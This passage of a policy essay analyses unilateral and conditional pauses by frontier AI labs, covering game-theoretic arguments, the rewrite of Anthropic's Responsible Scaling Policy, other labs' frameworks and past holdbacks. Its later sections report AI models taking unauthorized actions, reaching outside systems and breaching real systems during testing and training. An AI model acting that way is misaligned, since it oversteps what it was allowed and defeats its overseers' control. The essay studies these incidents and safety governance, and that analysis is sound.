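Both models treat the labs as identical, but much of the public argument about unilateral pauses assumes they differ. Anthropic's essay of June 2026 warned that a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up, and the essayist Scott Alexander made a longer case that autumn in "Against SURA" (short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition of SURA as the view that safety-minded companies must stop whatever their rivals do, that their safety-minded employees should quit, and that countries should restrict AI on their own, with "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway."

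Alexander does not oppose pauses as such. In a later reply, which Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes, he ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first. His second choice is a pause that the companies most concerned with alignment arrange among themselves. His case against stopping regardless of what others do has four main steps:

1. A mutual pause would be best, but it probably won't happen.
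2. If the race continues, the outcome depends heavily on who is ahead when AI becomes dangerous.
3. A careful lab in the lead can delay its release and use the time to make its AI safer.
4. A careful lab that stops alone gives up that lead, along with its influence over what happens next.

Mowshowitz criticizes most of Alexander's essay but thinks its best point is that a mutual pause would likely fail. There is little evidence about whether rivals would follow a lab that stopped. OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed short training pauses in the late summer of 2026, but Fortune (2026) reported that each had acted after incidents involving its own models, so the sequence cannot show that one lab's pause causes another's.

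The claim that it matters who leads is harder to test, because every lab can believe that it is the careful one. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, grants that Alexander's fallback plan is far more thoughtful in tone than the openly nationalist case for winning the race, but objects that it amounts to the same thing in practice. In both, people who consider themselves the good side speed up to be ready before anyone worse. Labs may still differ in how careful they are, though, and if they do, Alexander's argument gains some force. A careful lab presumably adds less danger than its rivals, so its absence removes less. Suppose one of Gan's three labs is half as dangerous as each of the others. If it nearly stops and they keep racing, the risk falls from 75 percent to about 67. It would fall to 61 percent if all three were equally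 dangerous.

Alexander's plan also needs a lead that is long enough to be useful. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) describes what looks like the same plan at Anthropic, which is to race to the most capable AI the company can control and then use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, the plan would leave time for very little safety research, and by the same reasoning a pause today would give up very little. A longer lead would strengthen the case for saving it for later, since researchers may learn more from a month with a nearly dangerous model than from a month with today's. But the lab would have to recognize the right moment to stop and follow through.

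Some critics think no single company's lead could be long enough. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. Amodei disagrees about how hard the technical problem is. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei says he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." He does not make that promise conditional on what rivals do.

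CA23 accepts that commercial success is extremely useful for shaping policy. A company that left the frontier for good would probably lose some of that influence. A brief pause is less likely to have that effect, especially if the company keeps selling its existing models and uses the pause to explain the danger. Mowshowitz thinks that extreme forms of stopping could do harm if the race continued. He expects more reasonable forms to help on balance, but admits that it is unclear whether the effect would be good or bad.

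### A pause that can end

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, accuses Alexander of attacking a weak version of the idea. Irving defends a version in which a frontier lab announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capability research as well. The lab moves the affected staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If other labs do not pause in response, it resumes training. In the terms used here, the pause starts unilaterally, but its continuation is conditional on rivals.

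Irving lets the company define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects. This is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, and the company can bring its definition closer to theirs later.

Pausing first is less risky for a lab that can resume racing if its rival doesn't follow. In the assurance game, a lab gets 3 in each round if both labs pause, 1 if both race and 0 if it pauses alone. Suppose it pauses alone for one trial round, then pauses for ten more if its rival follows and races for ten more if not. If q is the probability that the rival follows, the expected payoff is 30q + 10(1 − q), compared with 11 if both labs race throughout. The trial is therefore worthwhile if q is above 5 percent. If losing a round left the lab permanently behind, so that it got only 0.8 in each later round of racing, q would have to be above about 14 percent.

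These low thresholds considerably weaken Alexander's conclusion. A lab needs to think only that its rivals might follow, not that they probably will. The calculation assumes that the trial is short compared with the cooperation it could start, that the lab loses only modest ground, and that a rival, once persuaded, prefers to keep pausing. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival would instead take advantage of the trial unless it feared losing future cooperation.

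Moving staff to other work can help a lab maintain a pause. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* warns that capability researchers may break the pause inside the company or leave and speed up a competitor. It recommends giving staff early warning, other projects and even several years of paid leave. A lab can reassign many people at once. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and gave its pretraining researchers safeguard and security work.

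Product work also brings in money. A company can stop developing frontier capabilities while continuing with applications and sales, according to the discussion of *some thoughts on what would make me endorse an agi lab*. The same discussion includes a warning that narrow applications can yield components of more general AI. A company that moved its best researchers to product work would have to make sure they did not continue capability research under another name.

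Irving disputes the common assumption that a conditional pause is easier for a company to accept than a unilateral one because the company gives up nothing until its rivals act. A company that promises to pause if others do must later decide whether they really have, whether their pauses are comparable to its own, and what they will do next. The evidence will be ambiguous, and interpreting it takes game-theoretic reasoning that companies do not usually act on. An order to stop certain training runs on Monday is simpler, because managers know what it requires of them. Irving's limited pause does not fully avoid the problem, because somebody must still judge whether rivals have followed. But that judgment comes after the lab has stopped, so the lab stays paused by default, whereas under a purely conditional promise it would keep training.

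### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that a safety-minded lab can do more good by competing than by stepping aside. In what he calls a "race to the top," a leading lab adopts a safety practice, customers and potential recruits come to expect it, and competitors copy it to avoid looking careless.

The history of safety frameworks offers some support. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. However, the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so competition was not the only pressure on them. CA23 opposes Anthropic's overall strategy but grants that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

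A company gives up little by adopting a framework or a new safety test, compared with losing months of progress. Rivals may copy such precautions and still refuse to slow down, and Gan's model suggests that the precautions may even make them faster. In the model, if all three labs raised the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk under racing would fall from 75 to 54 percent. But the labs would also put all their remaining computing power into capability research, because each month of speed would now carry less danger. A common rule with the same share for safety would reduce the risk to about 4 percent. For similar reasons, Gan expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

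A lab that stays at the frontier to influence its rivals also adds a competitor. Gan's baseline risk is 53 percent with two racing labs instead of three. A third lab that entered the race would therefore have to persuade everyone to spend about five times as much on safety just to cancel the effect of its own entry. This comparison understates the case for a race to the top, because the model leaves out the benefits of a lab being more careful than its rivals or helping governments understand the danger. It also doesn't show that leaving now would undo the effect of having entered, since competitors keep whatever they have learned. Still, evidence that rivals copied some safety practices is not enough to show that competing reduced the danger overall.

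If one lab paused after a serious incident, and customers and regulators came to expect the same from others, the pause could become part of a race to the top. The benefit would then be much larger than Gan's figure for restraint by one lab, because Gan assumes that rivals respond only to changes in their chances of winning.

### Pledges that wait for others

Labs can also avoid going first by signing a pledge that binds nobody until enough others have signed. Suppose two labs can each sign a promise to pause that takes effect only if both sign. If only one signs, both keep racing and get a payoff of 1 each, as before. If both sign and keep their word, they get 3 each. A lab loses nothing by signing, whatever its rival does. This is true even in the prisoner's dilemma, because a lab that refuses to sign can no longer get a payoff of 4 by racing while its rival pauses.

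If a pledge to pause takes effect only once enough labs have signed, no lab risks stopping alone. Signatories would still be tempted to cheat, however, because one could race in secret while the others paused. In a prisoner's dilemma, the pledge therefore also needs inspection and a penalty for cheating.

A pledge among more than two labs needs a threshold for how many must sign before it takes effect. Under Gan's formula, if the other labs keep spending 50 percent on research, the risk is about 61 percent when one of three labs nearly stops, 39 percent when two do, and 6 percent when all three do. Each additional lab reduces the risk by more than the one before, which favors a high threshold. But requiring every lab to sign lets the one least worried about the danger veto the pledge. A lower threshold avoids that veto but gives any lab outside the pledge a better chance of winning the race.

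The number of signatures can also be misleading if the signers are small. The Paris Agreement therefore entered into force only after at least 55 countries had joined and those countries accounted for at least 55 percent of global emissions. An AI pledge could similarly take effect only after a minimum number of labs had signed and those labs held a minimum share of the computing power available for frontier training.

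A well-written pledge would also answer part of Irving's objection, because it could replace a difficult judgment about rivals with a list of facts to check. It would name the labs, the training runs that must stop, the evaluator who confirms that they have stopped and the date the pause begins. It could also use the trigger from *Coordinated Pausing*, a model's failure in agreed safety tests. Anthropic's conditional statement of June 2026 had the general form of such a pledge, but it did not define a pause or name the rivals that would have to stop.

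Companies may hesitate to say publicly that they would stop, for fear of alarming investors or encouraging competitors. A trusted intermediary could collect signatures privately and reveal them only once the threshold was reached. The pledge would also have to let every signatory resume if one broke it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the prospect of a renewed race keeps firms pacing themselves when the danger is moderate, but this deterrent works only if they discover a violation before the violator has built a lead worth keeping.

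## What did labs promise about stopping, and what became of the promises?

Frontier labs have made written promises about stopping since 2018, and most of them mention rivals, either as a reason to stop or as a reason to carry on. The first was in OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018. The company worried that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, could become a race with no time for safety precautions. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

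This clause is meant to ease a race by removing a competitor. In Armstrong's model, a leader with no close rival has room to be careful, so a runner-up that withdraws makes everyone safer. But the clause applies only if the other lab is ahead, is careful and has the right values, and OpenAI kept all three judgments for itself. Those conditions are easy to dispute when the leading labs are a few months apart and each tends to think itself the most careful, and OpenAI has never withdrawn in favor of a competitor.

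Anthropic made a more specific promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023, the first safety framework from a frontier lab. If a model reached a certain capability, such as giving real help to somebody making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if the safeguards for the next level were not ready in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

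The promise always had an exception, however. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception considerably. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate the risk. Both clauses were easy to miss, and the second was in a footnote.

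At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This is the broadest of the promises, because it covers training as well as release and has no exception for what rivals do. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the commitments are voluntary.

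The RSP worked much as Anthropic had intended while the required safeguards were affordable. In May 2025 the company switched on ASL-3 protections, which include automatic filters that block dangerous biological and chemical requests. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build better filters, at a reasonable cost to the company. The early rules were also precise enough for Anthropic to identify its own violations. Its review of the first year listed a round of tests finished three days late as a failure to meet the letter of the policy. However, Anthropic had not yet had to act on its promise to pause.

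### What Anthropic took out

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which drops the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said the biggest change was the move away from implied unilateral commitments to pause.

Anthropic's main reason was the collective-action problem. The old policy committed it to making its own models acceptably safe whether or not other developers did. But the danger to society depends on every developer, and if one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

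In announcing the change, Anthropic also described three practical difficulties:

- Its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not prove that the risk was high, and by the time slower laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available.
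- Governments had moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade them and other labs to act.
- One company might be unable to meet the higher safety levels. The research organization RAND has defined a security standard, SL5, for stopping the most capable state hackers, and considers it "currently not possible."

Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In simplified form:

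| What AI systems can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that misuse or theft of the model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
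| Sabotage the organizations that rely on them | Publish the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the level of risk | Make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a global catastrophe |
| Automate or dramatically speed up research, including AI research | Fund ambitious security projects, log and monitor all critical development work, test alignment systematically and obtain outside review | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed thieves, malicious insiders and the systems' own goals |

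In the first and third rows, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations. In the fourth, it expects only to lead the industry and says it cannot guarantee safety alone. The two columns therefore differ most where the danger is greatest. The old policy required security near SL4, which is meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model, but this is now only a recommendation.

Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in use, as Williams and Freund emphasize. It also added two forms of disclosure. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that the company will grade itself on but does not treat as binding. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic must explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it considers the industry-wide risk high but goes ahead partly because other companies' models pose that risk anyway, it must explain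 how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. When Anthropic relies heavily on that argument, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors, must also approve the report.

The policy now allows Anthropic to continue even when it finds the overall danger high, which the old policy seemed to forbid. That is hard to reconcile with the promise it signed in Seoul. Anthropic could answer that it has not declared any such risk intolerable, but a threshold does little to limit a company that may cross it whenever its rivals do.

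### When Anthropic would still delay

Appendix A of the policy contains what remains of the promise to stop. It covers three situations, and the first two concern "highly capable" models, those at the threshold for automating AI research:

1. **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
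2. **All its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that strong argument. It will then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
3. **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

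None of these commitments covers the labs' current situation, in which several companies are close together and there is no strong evidence about everyone's precautions. The first requires a clear lead, so it lapses as soon as a rival catches up. The second is a conditional pause that suits an assurance game, but it no longer applies if even one competitor has weak or secret safeguards.

Williams and Freund point out that the rewrite also reversed the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not have similar ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. If every lab adopted the old rule, all would start with strong safeguards and none would have an excuse to loosen them first. Under the new rule, they would all start with weaker safeguards and wait for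 evidence about the others. Both outcomes are stable in an assurance game, so the starting point can decide which one the labs end up in. However, a single reckless lab could release all the others from the old rule.

### The threshold arrives

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. In version 3.1, in April, it told readers who had asked whether it could still pause when the appendix did not require it that it had always been free to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, says that the company would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases that the appendix does not cover, but this does not commit Anthropic to any specific action. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on December 2, 2026, still lists version 3.4 as current.

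The more important revisions concern the threshold for automated AI research. In version 3.0, a model met it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic now also counts a doubling in the pace of progress that it observes or expects, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and that progress seems likely to accelerate further. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. Under version 3.4, the threshold would not apply if AI tools greatly sped up progress but other factors slowed it by as much.

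Four months later, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. Its amended share prospectus of November 10, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), bases the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress." A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though the company was uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner adds that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from the company's private figures, just short of double, and that most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking that the models had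 not yet crossed the threshold.

Meeting the threshold calls for Anthropic to follow its own plan in the last row of the table, including the security projects, the monitoring and the outside review, but doesn't oblige it to stop anything. Under the old policy, dramatic acceleration of AI research called for security strong enough to resist state-level thieves, and for a pause if that security was not ready. That rule might not have required a pause yet, because it applied to individual models and the November decision rests on future ones. But Anthropic had removed the rule less than nine months before announcing that it had reached this stage.

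OpenAI's main stopping rule first applied at about the same time. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required the company to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model and described the safeguards it would need. The company had already paused some training and delayed the release, so it acted at least partly in the spirit of the rule. But the framework had not specified the safeguards for this level, so OpenAI set the conditions for proceeding with Astra while it was waiting to do so.

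### Permission to follow a rival

Anthropic was not alone in making its safeguards depend on competitors. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covers the case in which another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements in that area, on three conditions:

1. It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm."
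2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer," and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if attackers can use another that is just as capable. Suppose OpenAI's model blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 60 percent. Attackers will mostly use the rival's. The third condition would allow OpenAI to drop to 61 percent, so the least careful company effectively sets the standard for everyone who follows this rule. The first condition might prevent this, for instance because authorities could still shut down the rival's service, but OpenAI makes that judgment itself.

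The reasoning is also weaker for some dangers than for others. A rival's careless release gives criminals an alternative to OpenAI's model, but it does not make OpenAI's model less likely to escape during a test. In Gan's model, each lab's accidents add to the danger for everyone.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 has a looser clause. It recommends some safeguards for the industry as a whole, and says that Google DeepMind's adoption of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols." Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind did not promise in that clause to announce a change or to remain safer than the rival that prompted it. This approach was already close to the one in Anthropic's version 3.0, which drew much criticism a year later.

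In its February 2025 framework, Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if the company could not reduce the risk. If a competitor's model already makes the same attack possible, Meta's model no longer enables it uniquely. The threshold for stopping then rises without Meta deciding to loosen a safeguard, and outsiders may never notice.

xAI, in its framework of August 2025, tied the release of a model partly to a test score. The model had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK, which measures whether a model lies under pressure. A fixed score does not move when a rival cuts corners, and anyone with access to the model can check it. However, the limit is a lenient one, and a model can pass a test of honesty and still be dangerous in other ways.

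All these companies wrote their exceptions before 2026. A lab that read its rivals' frameworks closely would have known that few rivals had promised to hold back regardless of the competition. The promises therefore gave labs little of the assurance they needed from one another.

### An honest correction or a failed promise?

Williams and Freund disliked the new RSP at first but later viewed it more favorably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which by its own reasoning would leave it behind and unable to do useful safety research. It could keep the promise and use the exit, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third, because a commitment that a company will not honor misleads everyone who relies on it.

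They also argue that the old policy created a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so might trigger a pause. The events of November fit this argument. Once a declaration could no longer trigger a pause, Anthropic made one based on forecasts, without waiting for proof from a finished model. But it did so in an amended prospectus, where securities law gives a company strong reasons to be frank about risks, and Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

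The less demanding promises have produced some results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company set a goal of finding ways around its own filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people for such discoveries. It reached the goal in October 2026, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose this goal because it believed it was achievable, so meeting it is little evidence of whether the company would accept a sacrifice it had not planned for.

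Critics put more weight on what people had believed about the policy. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on it, published an essay called "RSPs are pauses done right." Some critics say that Anthropic staff told them the policy was binding, and that they defended the company or went to work there partly for that reason. Williams and Freund accept the core of the complaint, writing that Anthropic gave the impression that its commitment to pause was binding and failed to correct it. The exit clause may answer the charge that Anthropic broke its promise, but it does not answer the complaint that the company gave a false impression, since few people would have been reassured by a promise they knew to be conditional.

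The timing also supports the critics. Anthropic kept the rule while compliance was manageable and removed it when the next level looked very difficult or impossible to meet. It presents the collective-action problem as the reason for the change, but OpenAI had described that problem in 2018, and Anthropic's own exit clauses show that it had considered rivals from the start. Anthropic did learn between 2023 and 2026 that its tests were less conclusive, and governments slower, than it had hoped. That explains why the policy did not persuade other labs and governments to follow, but a company that had meant to pause alone if necessary would not have needed them to follow.

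Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's October 2026 prospectus that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators by itself but will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A month later, Anthropic announced a six-week delay for its latest frontier model. Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January," according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Mowshowitz's conclusion was therefore too strong for a delay of weeks, though it may hold for a longer one. Amodei described the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, and nothing in Appendix A clearly required this one. In February, Anthropic had given up its promise to pause, and it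 chose the timing and length of the November delay itself.

Both readings can be right. Anthropic was probably correct that it would not have kept the old promise, and correcting it was better than leaving it in place. That is also the critics' point, because a promise to stop alone matters only when rivals keep going, and that is when Anthropic decided it could not be bound. Williams and Freund already doubted that the company would pause under the old rule. They argue that it could have replaced the rule with less demanding but firm commitments, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

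A lab that weakens a promise mostly risks its reputation. Amodei writes that when candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in that practice. By the same logic, a lab that retreats from a promise should lose candidates to more careful labs, but candidates have no such alternative if every lab's promises contain similar exceptions.

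Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. OpenAI's first moves afterwards were toward stricter rules, although an accident prompted them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Such a rule would make stopping the default, because a lab could not continue without a good enough argument. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on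 a framework to turn the practice into rules.

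## What happened when labs did hold back?

Labs have held back models or stopped training them several times since 2019, usually when no written promise required it. These cases show how long labs have been willing to wait, what their rivals did in the meantime and, less clearly, what the labs lost by waiting.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with paragraphs of fluent text, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam in bulk. Over the following months it published larger and larger versions while looking for signs of abuse. In August, two recent computer science graduates released a copy of about the same size as the full model, trained with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI published the full model in November, saying it had found no strong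 evidence of misuse. The company had no product to sell at the time, so it gave up little by waiting nine months. But the delay protected the public for only about six months, because other people could build the same thing cheaply once they knew it was possible.

Google held back longer and lost more. Its researchers described a capable chatbot, Meena, in January 2020, and the company presented a successor, LaMDA, in 2021. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had turned down the developers' requests to let the public try their chatbot, citing the company's standards for safety and fairness. Two of the lead developers left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023.

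Nobody knows how many of ChatGPT's users Google would have won by releasing a chatbot first. One partial measure of the cost of waiting is the $2.7 billion that Google reportedly paid in 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and bring back its founders. Google's caution was also partly commercial. It had a profitable search business and a reputation to protect, and a false answer that people would forgive in a start-up's product could have embarrassed Google badly.

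Anthropic had no such business to protect. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, as it explained a year later in its essay "Core Views on AI Safety," chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to the public in March 2023, once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed and a release would do less to speed up the race. This is the clearest early case of a lab giving up a possible lead to avoid speeding up the race. The delay did not prevent the race, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime. Anthropic may have lost its chance to become the lab consumers knew best, but it still became one of the leading labs.

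OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after more than six months of testing and safety work. In the meantime, it launched ChatGPT with an older model, and its partner Microsoft was using GPT-4 in Bing by February. OpenAI kept its lead despite the wait. No competitor's model overtook GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did in March 2024. In Armstrong's model, a lab with a large lead can be careful without falling behind. OpenAI's conduct in 2022 fits that, but the American labs are now much closer together.

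### Testing cut short

After ChatGPT's release, launch dates began to leave less time for testing. In April 2023 Bloomberg reported that the head of Google's responsible innovation team had overruled her own staff's assessment that Bard was not ready. Haste had already cost Alphabet about $100 billion of market value in one day that February, when an advertisement for Bard contained a factual error.

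OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the main safety tests into one week to meet the date and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A year later, the Financial Times reported that some testers of OpenAI's newer models had only days for their work, while GPT-4's testers had had six months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. But one GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that testers had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing, and a faster schedule could miss similar ones.

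These accounts rely heavily on anonymous employees and testers, and none shows that a shortened test led to serious harm. They do show that competition affects how carefully labs test, even when nobody openly decides to take a risk.

### Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws. Some had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades, Axios reported. Anthropic decided not to release this version generally. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a group of large technology companies, including its competitors Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic also offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits.

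Anthropic gave up whatever it would have earned by selling Mythos to everyone, but it kept selling its other models and did not stop training. Judging by the company's valuation that June, the decision did not deter investors.

The benefit to defenders depended on how soon another lab built something similar. On August 7, four months after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. The two companies use different tests, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, to which US officials had restricted access over the summer, may have closed part of the gap earlier. Defenders therefore probably had a head start of at most about four months.

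Anthropic's announcement also affected its competitors in a way that the models of racing leave out. According to Axios, it pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. Officials later forced restrictions on models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. A lab that holds back and explains why can therefore lead the government to impose similar limits on its rivals, though it can't control what the government does next.

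### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped work several times between July and September 2026, after incidents in which its models took unauthorized actions or reached outside systems during testing, training or internal use. The company kept releasing products throughout, and announced one of the pauses only after it had ended.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July 20 | Reported that it had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks |
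| July 21 | Disclosed the Hugging Face break-in |
| August 7 | Concluded that Astra might have critical hacking abilities |
| August 18 | Announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks |
| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra |
| September 20 | Stopped one training run after an incident, and later all training of its most capable models |
| Week of September 21 | Released the GPT-6 Sol and Luna models |
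| September 28 | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October |
| October 1 | Resumed training |

The first halt affected only OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model failed in new ways during limited internal use, and that the company's existing tests had not caught these failures. OpenAI withdrew access and used what it had learned to design new tests.

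The company went further after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says it immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided job by job what could restart. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was a separate measure. OpenAI announced that pause on August 18 without giving a start or end date. Altman had said in July that the break-in forced the company to pause training, but he may have meant the earlier halt in the research clusters.

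*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development because of safety concerns. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. Some projects were halted for longer than two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that many jobs involving Astra or hacking research, as well as the largest planned run, were still on hold on August 18 and could not restart until they met a tougher security standard. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first, so the pause also changed the order of research.

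The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that days before the August announcement, OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, argued that it did not need a pause on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, and pointed to a 186-page risk report. But Anthropic had recently discovered that its models had also breached real systems during testing. It paused some training only later, after Claude took unauthorized actions.

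OpenAI released Astra 27 days after concluding that the model might be critical, and 16 days after announcing the pause. Five days after the release, Axios reported, the company revealed that a still more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The August pause did not visibly interrupt OpenAI's products or research, though both might have advanced faster without it.

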